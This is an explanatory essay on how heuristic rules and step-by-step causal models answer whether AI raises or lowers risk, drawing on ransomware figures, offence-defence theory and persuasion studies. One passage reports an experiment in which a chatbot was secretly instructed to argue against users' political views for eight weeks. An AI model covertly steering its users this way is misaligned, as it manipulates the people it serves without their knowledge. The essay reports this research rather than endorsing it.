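# Heuristic Arguments and Detailed Causal Models in Debates about AI's Net Effect on Risk

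## What is the difference between a heuristic argument and a causal model?

People argue in two ways about whether artificial intelligence (AI) makes the world more or less dangerous. A *heuristic argument* applies a general rule or a past pattern to the case, without tracing how the outcome would come about. "People have always feared new technology and the fears were mostly overblown, so fears about AI are overblown too" is a heuristic argument. A *causal model* is a description of each step from a cause to an outcome, with a likelihood or a size for each one. An estimate of how many criminals will write phishing emails with AI, how many recipients will click, and what each click will cost is a small causal model. The phrase "heuristic arguments" also refers to a separate mathematical research programme on estimating what neural networks do.

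In a typical exchange on social media, someone warns that advanced AI can help anybody make a biological weapon, so a single deranged person could ruin everything. Someone else replies that they will have their own AI design the vaccine. Another person adds that a well-behaved AI will deal with the badly behaved one. Each person is relying on a general rule. The first rule is that making harm easier leads to more harm, the second is that whatever helps attackers also helps defenders, and the third is that good users with equal power can stop bad ones.

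None of the speakers describes the steps between the capability and the harm. The person with the weapon design would still have to get materials, make the agent and release it before anyone noticed. The vaccine would have to pass testing, be manufactured and reach people faster than the disease did. Someone would need to have placed the well-behaved AI where it could detect the attack and act. The defender may win at every step, but the exchange cannot settle this because all its rules can be true together. AI may make both attack and defence easier, and which effect is larger remains open.

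That question is about the *net effect*, which is the change in total risk after adding the increases and subtracting the decreases. If AI caused 500 extra break-ins a year at a group of companies and AI monitoring stopped 700 others, the net effect would be 200 fewer break-ins a year, even though a warning about the 500 would have been correct.

*Uplift* is how much better someone does at a task with AI than with the best tools otherwise available. A fraudster who writes fluent French with a chatbot, but could have done nearly as well with a translation program, gains very little uplift. *Marginal risk* is the risk a technology adds to what existing tools make possible. For example, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in November 2026, but said the tools involved gave typical attackers no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency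 seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AI made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper.

A *bottleneck* is the step that limits the whole process, so improving other steps changes little. A gang with only enough negotiators for ten victims a month gains almost nothing from software that lets it break into a hundred. An AI can therefore provide a large, accurately measured uplift but add little marginal risk, because it may be helping with a step that wasn't the bottleneck.

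### The inside view and the outside view

This distinction partly overlaps with an older one between the inside view (reasoning from how the particular case works) and the outside view (reasoning from how similar cases turned out). The past cases a forecaster draws on are called the *reference class*.

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) gives the standard example. In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision-making. He asked everyone to write down how long the rest of the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how other teams had fared from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and thought this team was slightly below average. Those other teams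 were the reference class, and the expert had already known about them when the team made its estimates. The team dropped the subject, carried on, and finished about eight years later.

The distinction between heuristic arguments and causal models only partly matches the one between the outside view and the inside view. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo listed the methods that people in debates about AI call by each name. "Outside view" had come to cover extending a trend line, deferring to a crowd, correcting by feel for a suspected bias, and distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. "Inside view" covered detailed models, but also trusting a few well-informed people and going by intuition after imagining a scenario in detail. Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines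 appeared on both lists.

"Defenders get AI too" is a heuristic argument, but people who make it usually haven't counted any past cases. Some writers do cite the record of wars and computer security, which they read as showing a rough balance between attack and defence. Trusting a few experts can be taken for an inside view, though it supplies no causal steps. A causal model normally includes reference classes, since figures such as the share of victims who pay a ransom come from past cases.

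This affects how much credit a rule deserves. Kahneman's expert had a rule based on real cases that closely resembled the one at hand. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Kokotajlo objects that people use that method's reputation to support what are really hunches. A common defence of the outside view is that nobody has seen AI reach and pass human abilities, so outside-view considerations are all anyone has. Kokotajlo thinks this is backwards, and it is hard to disagree, because the outside view is useful when a forecaster has many past cases, and without any there is no reference class to consult.

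### One question answered both ways

The question of whether AI will increase losses from ransomware illustrates the difference. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays. Many gangs now steal data as well, or instead, and demand money to keep it private.

A heuristic argument can quickly answer whether AI will increase losses from cybercrime by applying a general rule. One rule is that people do more of an activity when it gets cheaper. It predicts that losses will rise, because AI makes it cheaper to research victims, write convincing emails and produce code. Another rule is that the effects cancel out when both sides get the same technology. It predicts that losses will stay about where they were, because security teams get the same AI as attackers. Both rules sound reasonable, and neither comes with a reason to prefer it to the other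 in this case.

By steps, one first writes down what the losses consist of:

losses = attacks attempted × share that succeed × (share of victims who pay × average payment + average cost of recovery and lost business)

AI can push each of these terms up or down, and they need not move together. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* (2026) gives figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Specialised hackers sell gangs access to victims' networks, and the average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. Chainalysis warned that AI and bulk collections of stolen logins were industrialising this trade. Claimed attacks grew by 50 per cent in 2025, but ransom income stayed roughly flat. Chainalysis had traced about $820 million in ransoms for the year, against $892 million for 2024, and expected late discoveries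 to bring the 2025 total to about $900 million.

The missing term is the share of victims who pay. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (2026) reports that it fell from 63 per cent in 2024 to 29 per cent in 2025. If the two series describe the same victims, 1.5 times as many attacks at 29/63 of the old payment rate gives about 0.69 times as many payers, so the average payment must have risen by about 45 per cent to keep the total level. Chainalysis attributed the refusals to better incident response and pressure from regulators. The gangs' bottleneck therefore seems to have been getting victims to pay, and easier break-ins did little to change that.

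A much smaller sample from 2026 shows the same pattern. Hinton (2026) reported in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* that the security firm GuidePoint handled 29 ransom negotiations in the third quarter, up from 18 a year earlier. The share of clients who paid fell from half to just under 21 per cent, while the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000. That makes nine payers before and about six after, so the total paid fell from roughly $2.2 million to $1.9 million even though the caseload grew by 61 per cent. Six payers are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the arithmetic illustrates how the terms offset one another.

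Ransoms are only part of the losses, though. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders at organisations hit by ransomware, found that the median payment had dropped from $1 million to $769,000 while the average cost of recovery had risen 11 per cent to $1.7 million. One attack, on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times all the ransoms Chainalysis had traced for 2025. Losses held steady if measured by ransoms alone, but probably rose if measured by total damage.

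None of these figures isolates AI's effect. *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey of victims, who are poorly placed to know how the same attack would have gone without AI. It is better to estimate AI's contribution to each term separately. The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) did something like this for the stages of an attack. It rated the expected uplift for novice criminals as significant, from a low base, in phishing and other deception, and as nil in "lateral movement", which means getting from the first compromised machine to the rest of the network. If that was right, novices with AI would get into more networks than they could exploit. The access market looks a little like that. Darkweb IQ, the source of the price figures, described an oversupply of access that is cheap but hard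 to use.

The stepwise answer also relies on rules of thumb. Anyone who uses the equation to forecast 2027 must assume a payment rate, and the natural assumption, that it will stay low, extrapolates a trend. Estimates of the inputs also vary. In the Sophos survey, 48 per cent of victims with encrypted data paid. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80 per cent of the incidents the firm handled were resolved without payment. Part of the gap presumably comes from counting different victims, since Coveware's cases include thefts where the attackers encrypted nothing.

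The difference between a heuristic argument and a causal model is one of degree, but the labels are still useful because they mark a practical difference in how a disagreement can proceed. Two people who disagree about whether "AI helps attackers" can do little except repeat themselves, whereas two people who disagree about the payment rate can check whose victims each is counting. Whether one chain of reasoning should outweigh many rough rules is a separate question, which the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky described as a choice between sequence thinking and cluster thinking.

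### Direction, size, timing and what to do

Someone who asks about AI and ransomware may want to know the direction, size, or timing of the effect, or what to do about it. A heuristic can answer one of these questions without answering the others.

Heuristic rules are best at predicting the direction of a change. The NCSC judged in 2024 that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the following two years, and its follow-up looking ahead to 2027 expected further increases through better versions of existing methods. Volume rose in 2025, and the third quarter of 2026 set a record on two separate counts, with 2,760 victims counted by GuidePoint and 2,627 claimed attacks counted by the research firm Comparitech (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*). Someone using only the rule "cheaper attacks mean more attacks" would have predicted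 this increase, though AI was one cause among several and the same person might well have been wrong about ransom income.

The size of the effect is harder to establish. The 2024 assessment graded uplift in words, from "minimal" to "significant", without giving numbers. It also said that defensive uses of AI were likely to offset some of the threat, but that working out how much would take more research. An insurer setting premiums could not have done much with that, because it needs the net effect in money, which means estimating every term in the equation.

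A rule about costs is equally consistent with a surge in cyberattacks next month and one in five years. In early November 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, noted that large vendors were already fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Predicting when the rise would come requires knowing how long attackers take to turn a newly found flaw into a working attack and how long organisations take to install the fix.

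Sometimes knowing whether a risk is rising or falling is enough to decide what to do. Tested backups are worth having whether attacks grow by 5 per cent or by 50, and Sophos found that victims restored from backups in 66 per cent of the cases where attackers had encrypted data. But choosing between precautions requires knowing which step the attackers are using. Malicious email and phishing started half of the attacks in that survey, while exploited software flaws started only 18 per cent, down 14 points in a year. A company that put its whole budget into patching after reading about AI finding software flaws would have protected itself against the less common method. Coveware warned senior partners at law firms in October 2026 that gangs were taking their phone numbers from the firms' websites, calling them and talking their way to the data on a single laptop. A backup doesn't help against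 a gang that encrypts nothing and only threatens to publish the data.

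## Who gains when AI helps both attackers and defenders?

In the ransomware example, one of the two rules held that the effects cancel out when both sides get the same technology. Political scientists have argued about a more general form of this question for almost fifty years, using the term *offence-defence balance* for how easy attacking is compared with defending. Most of their work concerns armies, but it also shows what a contest would have to be like for the two effects to cancel.

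### From Jervis to a ratio

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the theory its standard form in 1978. He began from the *security dilemma*, in which a country that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too. When defending is easier than attacking, the dilemma is mild, because a country can make itself much safer while threatening others only slightly. When attacking is easier, even a country that wants nothing from its neighbours may strike first. Beliefs about the balance also matter. In 1914 Europe's governments expected a short war that would favour the attacker, although machine guns and barbed wire already gave the defender the advantage.

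Jervis's idea contained two questions that can have different answers. One is how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar an attacker spends. The other is whether moving first is an advantage when forces are fixed. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann separated them in 1998 and kept "balance" for the first. They defined it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3:1.

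Jack Levy objected in 1984 that the idea of an offense-defense balance was too vague and too broad to be useful in theory. Some writers meant the ease of conquering territory, while others meant the character of the weapons or the resources an attacker needs. A claim that was plausible under one meaning could be false or trivially true under another. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio addresses part of this objection, but scholars still disagree about whether geography, tactics and morale belong in the balance along with weapons.

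The historical evidence is also inconclusive. Fearon (2013), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, called the empirical support for offense-defense theory "decidedly mixed". In the theory's favour, nuclear weapons help the defender and have coincided with peace between the major powers. Distance also helps the defender, and since 1648 states that share a border have fought far more often than states that don't. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, thought the balance important to debates about a conflict between humans and a hostile AI, but often undertheorised in them. O'Keefe recommended some humility, because experts still contest the theory after decades of work.

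### One balance for each contest

Specifying which offense-defense balance is meant resolves part of Levy's complaint. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) treat a balance as existing only for a stated goal, form of conflict and set of actors. Historians who describe how the balance moved over the centuries usually mean the balance for European states trying to capture one another's territory, and we can't infer from that what the balance is for criminals trying to steal a hospital's records.

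In computer security, who gains from AI depends heavily on which goal is considered. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists several things people might mean when they say that attackers have the advantage online. They might mean that defenders spend more, that attacks do a lot of damage, that a small country can use the threat of attack to put pressure on a large one, or that defence is a nuisance, for example because people have to remember many passwords. Damage could fall while spending and nuisance rise, if the spending works.

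Lohn also collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. One familiar argument for attackers is that they need to succeed only once, while one for defenders is that an attacker must get through every layer of defence. Both are reasonable general rules. Lohn considered how AI would change each argument and found that it would strengthen some, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged, with no single answer for computer security as a whole. In Lohn's view, defining one overall balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable, and the useful question is whether AI shifts the advantage towards attackers or defenders.

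The answer depends just as much on which actors are considered. Unlike a small firm, a major bank can pay a team to watch its network around the clock. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) deals with "trailing-edge" organisations, which lag behind in technology. Most steps of an attack used to need skilled people, so the supply of skilled labour limited the number of attacks. AI that replaces this labour could allow far more of them. A firm that hasn't changed its security would face the extra attacks without any extra defence, even if "defenders get AI too" is true of defenders on average.

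### What happens when both sides do more

Even with the goal, the form of conflict and the actors fixed, the balance can change simply because both sides put in more effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a contest with a *contest success function*, a formula that turns the two sides' investments into the attacker's expected success:

E[S] = F(A, D)

A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's, in money, soldiers or hours of work. S measures how well the attack goes, for example in square miles captured, and E[S] is its expected value, the average over many repetitions.

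This function gives two measures of the balance. *Ratio-for-success* is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment an attacker would need to achieve a given level of success against that defender. A higher number means an easier attack. *Success-from-a-ratio* is the attacker's expected success when the ratio of the two investments is fixed, say at one to one. Both can change as the defender's investment grows. The older way of describing the balance as 3:1 hides this, because it suggests that if $3 million just beats $1 million, then $6 million must just beat $2 million. That can fail when, for example, the defender is building a border wall. An attacker can walk around the end of a half-built wall, so the second half is worth much more to the defender than the first.

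Their main example for computers is the search for *zero days*, which are flaws in software that its developers and users don't know about. In the model, an attacker acquires a zero day by finding a flaw that the defender hasn't found. The expected number is:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

N is the total number of flaws in the software. A and D are the attacker's and the defender's search effort, measured so that one unit finds one flaw on average. "min" means the smaller of the two numbers in the brackets. The formula uses it because nobody can find more flaws than there are. The part before the multiplication sign is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of flaws the defender has missed.

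If a program has ten flaws and the attacker and defender search equally hard, then at an effort of 2 each finds two flaws. The defender has missed eight-tenths of the total, so the attacker can expect to hold 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 flaws unknown to the defender. The table shows how this changes as both sides search harder. Its last column gives the chance that the attacker holds at least one flaw unknown to the defender, if the number each side finds at random exactly equals its effort.

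| Effort on each side | Unknown flaws the attacker can expect | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 4 | 2.4 | over 99% |
| 5 | 2.5 | over 99% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

If both sides raise their effort from 2 to 4, the attacker gains, but if both go from 5 to 10, the attacker is left with nothing. At low effort the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more flaws that the defender has missed, but at high effort the defender has found nearly everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the term *offensive-then-defensive scaling* for cases where equal growth in both sides' effort first helps the attacker and later the defender. The ratio of attacker to defender effort needed for success follows the same pattern. To find one flaw the defender doesn't know about, an attacker needs an effort of 2 against a defender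 at 5, but 10 against a defender at 9, and no amount of effort is enough once the defender goes above 9.

The last column shows a different result for the same contest. A spy agency that wants a stockpile of flaws is much worse off at 9 than at 5, but a criminal who needs only one way in is hardly affected. Defence stops that criminal only when it is almost complete.

### How much depends on the assumptions

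Where the two sides stand on this curve depends on N, and nobody knows N for a real program. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders, so defensive searching does little to disarm them. The formula gives the same result when each side finds only a small share of the N flaws. With 1,000 flaws and ten finds on each side, the attacker can expect 9.9 of its ten to be unknown to the defender. Now suppose AI helps both sides equally, in the sense that it multiplies their finds by the same factor. If the factor is ten, the attacker can expect to have 90 flaws that the defender has not found. If it is fifty, the attacker can expect 250, and if it is a hundred, the attacker has none.

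The formula also assumes that the flaws one side finds are independent of those the other side finds, that no new flaws appear during the search, and that each unit of effort yields as many flaws as the one before.

Independence is doubtful if both sides use similar AI tools, because similar tools will probably find many of the same flaws, which would help the defender. If both sides search with an effort of 4 and find the same four flaws, the attacker has none left to exploit instead of 2.4. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might well have this effect, so they called the short-term impact of automation ambiguous, even though the attacker gains first in their basic model.

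New flaws make the defender's task harder. Finding all ten flaws in a program helps little if next month's update adds ten more. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, the long run clearly favours defence if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than developers add new ones.

Diminishing returns preserve the basic pattern, but it can take much more effort for the threat to decline. Suppose each unit of effort finds a random flaw, which the searcher may already have. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker can then expect to have about 2.4 flaws that the defender hasn't found at an effort of 5 on each side, 2.3 at 10 and 1.1 at 20. Doubling effort from 5 to 10 therefore removes almost none of the threat, whereas it removed all of it in the basic model. The model also assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds, which real organisations often fail to do.

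The same pattern appears in a model of invasion, where the defender spreads troops along a border and the attacker masses them at a few points. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, there are ten possible points of attack, each with room for one unit of troops, and the attacker loses two units for every defending unit at a point. If each side has two units, the defender has a fifth of a unit at each point, and 1.2 attacking units break through. If each side has five units, the defender has half a unit at each point, and no attacking units break through.

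Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together enough to produce the pattern. First, a defender who fully covers a point must be able to hold it. Second, with enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every point. Third, at some lower level of investment, the attacker must be able to find gaps. Fourth, the attack as a whole must achieve something if it succeeds at any point, and fail otherwise.

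Missiles fired at a ship probably fail the condition about covering every point. If A missiles face D interceptors, each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its target, and each surviving missile has a chance Q of hitting the ship, then the expected number of hits is:

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If interceptors work 90 per cent of the time and every surviving missile hits, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten. The defender could keep hits from rising as both sides grow only by filling the sky with interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Drones that hover and coordinate might avoid this problem, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible, though far from certain, that growing drone swarms will eventually favour the defender.

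### Plugging, watching, verifying and examining

How a defender responds to a weakness can matter more than how many they find. The economist Tom Cunningham has sketched four stylised cases, two about the search for weaknesses and two about forgery, in what he describes as a very loose piece of theory.

An intruder and an owner each find three of the ten holes in a fence at random. Whether the owner plugs three holes or can only post a guard at each, the intruder can expect to know of 2.1 usable holes. If both sides then get an AI that finds all ten, an owner who can plug holes closes them all, and the intruder has no way in. An owner with three guards can still watch only three holes, which leaves the intruder seven. The AI improves both sides' searches equally in both cases, but the owner who relies on guards ends up worse off because better search doesn't provide more guards. Many companies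 are in this position with some of their equipment, such as an old machine that they can't update and can only monitor.

In the forgery cases, the attacker submits an item, the defender decides whether to accept it, and both have the same AI detector. Sometimes the defender can *verify* what matters by looking at the item. For example, a website that bans threats can tell whether a post contains one by reading it. A better detector helps the website, because a user who rewrites a threatening post until it passes a perfect detector must remove the threat.

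At other times the defender can examine only how an item looks, but what matters is a fact about the outside world, such as whether a finance director really sent an email. A better detector then helps the forger, who can run drafts through it and send the one that passes. With a perfect detector to practise on, the forger can produce an email that looks exactly like a real one. Cunningham therefore guesses that AI favours defenders in catching posts that break a site's rules, and favours attackers in phishing and deepfakes.

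These are guesses, and they depend on details that Cunningham's sketch leaves out. If a company keeps its detector private, forgers can't practise against it. Defenders can also sometimes change which kind of contest they are in. An employee can phone the finance director to check the outside fact directly, and a firm can replace an unrepairable machine and go back to fixing security flaws. So who gains from AI may depend less on the AI than on how defenders have arranged to use it.

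### A known balance can still leave welfare open

Suppose someone did show that AI tips a particular contest towards attackers. It would seem to follow that people are worse off, and Jervis's theory suggests as much. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argue that this isn't always so. They modelled two identical states that each choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. In the main version of the model, the attacker's chance of winning is:

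mA / (mA + D)

A and D are now the attacker's and the defender's arms, and m is the advantage of attacking. If m is 1/3, an attacker needs three times the defender's arms to have an even chance of winning, and if m is 3, the defender needs three times the attacker's.

When m is very low, a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. As m rises, each state must spend more on deterrence, and this spending is a pure loss because nobody can consume weapons. Eventually neither state can afford enough weapons to deter the other, and war breaks out. Up to this point, the model agrees with the traditional view.

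But once war is unavoidable and m is above 1, a further rise in m makes the two states better off in total. Striking first then matters more than having the larger army, so both sides arm less. When the armies are equal and m is 1, an attacker who adds 1 per cent to its arms raises its chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points. When m is 10, the gain is about 0.08 points, which may not be worth the money. Wars also get shorter. Bressler and his co-authors set the chance that a military operation ends in stalemate at 1/(m + 1), so a war takes an average of two operations when m is 1 and 1.1 when m is 10.

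Total welfare therefore follows a U shape, highest when defence is strong, lowest in between, and partly recovering when offence is dominant. Napoleon's campaigns show how this balance affects the scale of war. Central Europe's roads and rich farmland suited an attacker, and in 1805 Napoleon invaded Austria with 210,000 men and took Vienna in just over two months. He assembled 685,000 men before invading Russia in 1812 because its distances and poorer land suited the defender, and most of that army died, deserted or were captured.

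Bressler and colleagues urge caution about the result. Strong defence is still best for everyone, and leaders have often started long wars because they wrongly expected quick ones. The U shape also disappears if war is so destructive that even certain victory isn't worth having, as may be true between nuclear powers that can each retaliate. Peace then holds whatever the balance. "Welfare" in the model means the combined payoffs of the two states, and part of the gain from a decisive war is that the winner can stop buying arms because the loser no longer exists. Someone who cares about the people of the losing state may not call that an improvement. But the model shows that knowing m isn't enough to predict the effect on welfare, because a rise from 0.1 to 1 and a rise from 1 to 10 can have opposite effects, even though both favour the attacker.

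### When the two effects would cancel

In the formula for war, the attacker's chance of winning depends only on the ratio of the two armies' strength, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. If a contest works like this and AI multiplies both sides' strength by the same factor, the effects on the attacker's chance of success cancel, and "both sides get AI" is a complete answer. Missile defence and the search for software flaws don't work like this. Anyone who says that the effects of AI will cancel is making a claim about how a particular contest works, usually without having examined it.

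Because both attackers and defenders get AI, a forecast that counts only the attackers' gains is incomplete, and many warnings about AI are incomplete in this way. But the fact that both sides get AI can't show whether the net effect is positive, negative or zero. For software flaws, the net effect depends on what share of the flaws each side has already found and on whether the defender in question uses AI at all. Even a constant chance of success per attack wouldn't keep the harm constant if attackers tried more often, as ransomware gangs did in 2025.

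## Does making a harmful act cheaper lead to more of it?

Ransomware gangs attempted more attacks in 2025 as access to victims' networks got cheaper. This fits the *cost-reduction argument*, a very common argument that because AI makes an activity cheaper, there will be more of it. People apply it to hacking, fraud, propaganda and lawsuits. It has a stronger basis than most general rules because it comes from the economics of demand.

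The strongest form of the argument assumes that each potential attacker goes ahead if an attack is worth more to them than the money, time, effort and risk of prison it involves. If an attack comes to involve less of these, everyone who was willing before is still willing, and some people who weren't may change their minds. So the number of attempts can't fall unless something else changes too. This holds even if attackers aren't clever and don't calculate precisely, as long as the reduction puts nobody off.

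That settles the direction of the effect but not its size. For harm to rise a lot, the part that AI makes cheaper has to be a substantial share of the total cost. Cost also has to be what holds people back, rather than a lack of interest or of a skill they can't buy. And victims, police and online platforms have to carry on as before instead of adapting.

### An 80 per cent saving on 30 per cent of the cost

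Suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $30,000 for researching the target and writing the code. AI cuts the cost of those two stages by 80 per cent, to $6,000. The whole attack now costs $76,000, or 24 per cent less. If attackers as a group keep spending the same total, they will make about a third more attempts (100/76 ≈ 1.32). Someone who knew only that AI cut costs by 80 per cent might have expected five times as many.

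Better AI wouldn't change this much. Even if it did both stages for free, the other stages would still cost $70,000, and attempts would be up by 43 per cent. An 80 per cent saving on those other stages instead would bring the total down to $44,000 and more than double the attempts. Free planning is also little use to someone who lacks a skill the attack requires and can't hire anyone who has it at any price, as may be true of laboratory work for biological weapons.

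The inverse-proportion rule also leaves out attackers' budgets. Someone with $80,000 can't carry out a $100,000 attack, so the effect of a price cut depends on how many people have budgets between the old and new prices. Say 100 people want to carry out the attack, 5 of them can afford it at $100,000, and the price falls to $76,000. If one of the other 95 has at least $76,000, 6 people can now afford it. If 35 of them do, 40 can. The same discount raises the number of people who can afford the attack by a fifth in the first case and eightfold in the second. The eightfold rise is a *threshold effect*, in which a small change in a cause produces a large change in the outcome because it crosses a limit.

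There is no record of how much would-be attackers can spend, because crime figures don't include people who couldn't afford an attack. A series of price drops that led to few additional attacks is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the next one.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe how this works for the cost of training AI models in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Training a program to label images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. When a price falls this far, as the price of sequencing a genome also has, many more people can afford to pay it. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the *access effect*. They also describe a *performance effect*, in which the same savings let the biggest spenders train stronger models than before. The biggest spenders should therefore reach a dangerous capability first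 and have some time to build defences before it spreads. That time is short if a developer publishes its model, because others can then use it without paying to train their own.

Harm may not rise as much as attempts do. If attempts rise by a third and defenders cut the share that succeed by a quarter, the number of successful attacks doesn't change. Ransomware victims did something similar in 2025 by refusing to pay. Criminals also switch between crimes. If the extra attackers would otherwise have run investment scams, total crime rises by less than the number of attacks.

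### More propaganda and more belief

Political disinformation is a good test of the argument because AI made convincing text and images very cheap to produce just before an unusually busy year of elections. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reviews warnings of mass propaganda from scholars, governments and industry leaders, many of them made in 2023 and 2024. In one scenario, a hostile foreign power would produce unprecedented amounts of personalised political content, causing civil unrest and a collapse of confidence in democracy.

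*Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that in the 2024 elections, people made less use of AI to fake events and meetings with candidates than researchers had expected. Influencers and political consultants did use AI, but they tended to make it obvious or to use it to promote their own side, because getting caught in a deception carries legal and reputational risks. AI had made fakes cheaper to produce but had not reduced those risks.

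In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that only around 1 per cent of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classed as AI-generated. That figure probably misses some AI-written text, which is hard to recognise, and even 1 per cent can be a lot of posts when the total is very large. They also thought AI had probably contributed to the high level of covert influence campaigns, since several sources described operators using it to scale up. But when AI companies investigated campaigns that had used their models, they found little evidence that people had shared the material widely.

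So there was probably more content, without much sign of more belief. The two come apart because several things have to happen in between:

minds changed = messages produced × people who see each message × chance that seeing it changes a mind

When writing costs less, people produce more messages, but readers have no more time to read them, so the average message may reach fewer people. Bengio and colleagues note that distributing content often costs more than creating it. If a campaign spends $1,000 on writing and $9,000 on distribution, making the writing free lets it reach only 11 per cent more people on the same budget.

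In two survey experiments with about 10,400 people, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were roughly as persuasive as a video of a human advocate and real campaign advertisements. Including the cost of getting voters to take part, they estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each voter persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. By the inverse-proportion rule, this should produce between 1.35 and 2.1 times as many persuaded voters. Chen and colleagues didn't expect anything like that in the near term, because getting another million people to talk politics with a chatbot is much harder than buying more television advertising. The average cost in a small trial therefore isn't much guide to the cost of persuading additional voters on a large scale.

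AI has since become more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had AI models argue about policy with 76,977 people, and moved their stated agreement by about 12 percentage points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 a frontier model could beat expert human persuaders who had prepared and had incentives to win. The same paper cautions that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each viewer, so better arguments may matter less than reach. It also leaves open how often AI persuasion replaces persuasion people would have encountered anyway, and the net effect depends on this.

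In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in everyday use. They built their own chatbot and let 3,160 registered American voters get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

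That single conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved them by 0.034. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would shift the vote by about 21 percentage points and 1 percentage point, respectively. The experiment was too small to distinguish the smaller effect from zero.

Lack of exposure explains only part of this gap. The chatbot found an opening in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never saw basic income mentioned, even though the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings. But Velez and colleagues estimated that even on people who received at least one hidden argument, the effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two, which leaves a factor of five to explain. A passing remark in a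 conversation about something else probably isn't very persuasive. The hidden arguments had a median length of 54 words per conversation, against 212 in the open one. Fading may also have contributed, since the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation straight afterwards.

A company could make its chatbot push harder, but users noticed even this gentle version. They rated the chatbot slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. People may also learn to resist such persuasion. Orchinik and Rand report in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) that a little teaching about AI helps, although Bengio and colleagues had found little evidence for such measures earlier that year.

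AI propaganda could still do harm despite these results. The hidden-persuasion experiment concerned a company steering its own users, which is a different threat from a foreign government flooding social media with posts. Participants also knew they were in a study, and a company could train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to. A shift of 1 point would also decide some elections. But the argument that AI will change what voters believe because it makes propaganda nearly free leaves out the steps that have mattered most so far.

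### Cheaper than what?

The cost-reduction argument also needs a baseline, because AI makes a crime cheaper only if it beats the tools the criminal already had. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework around this point. They were concerned with open models, whose *weights* (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download, and they asked what marginal risk these add to closed models and older tools. An analyst following their framework would:

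1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
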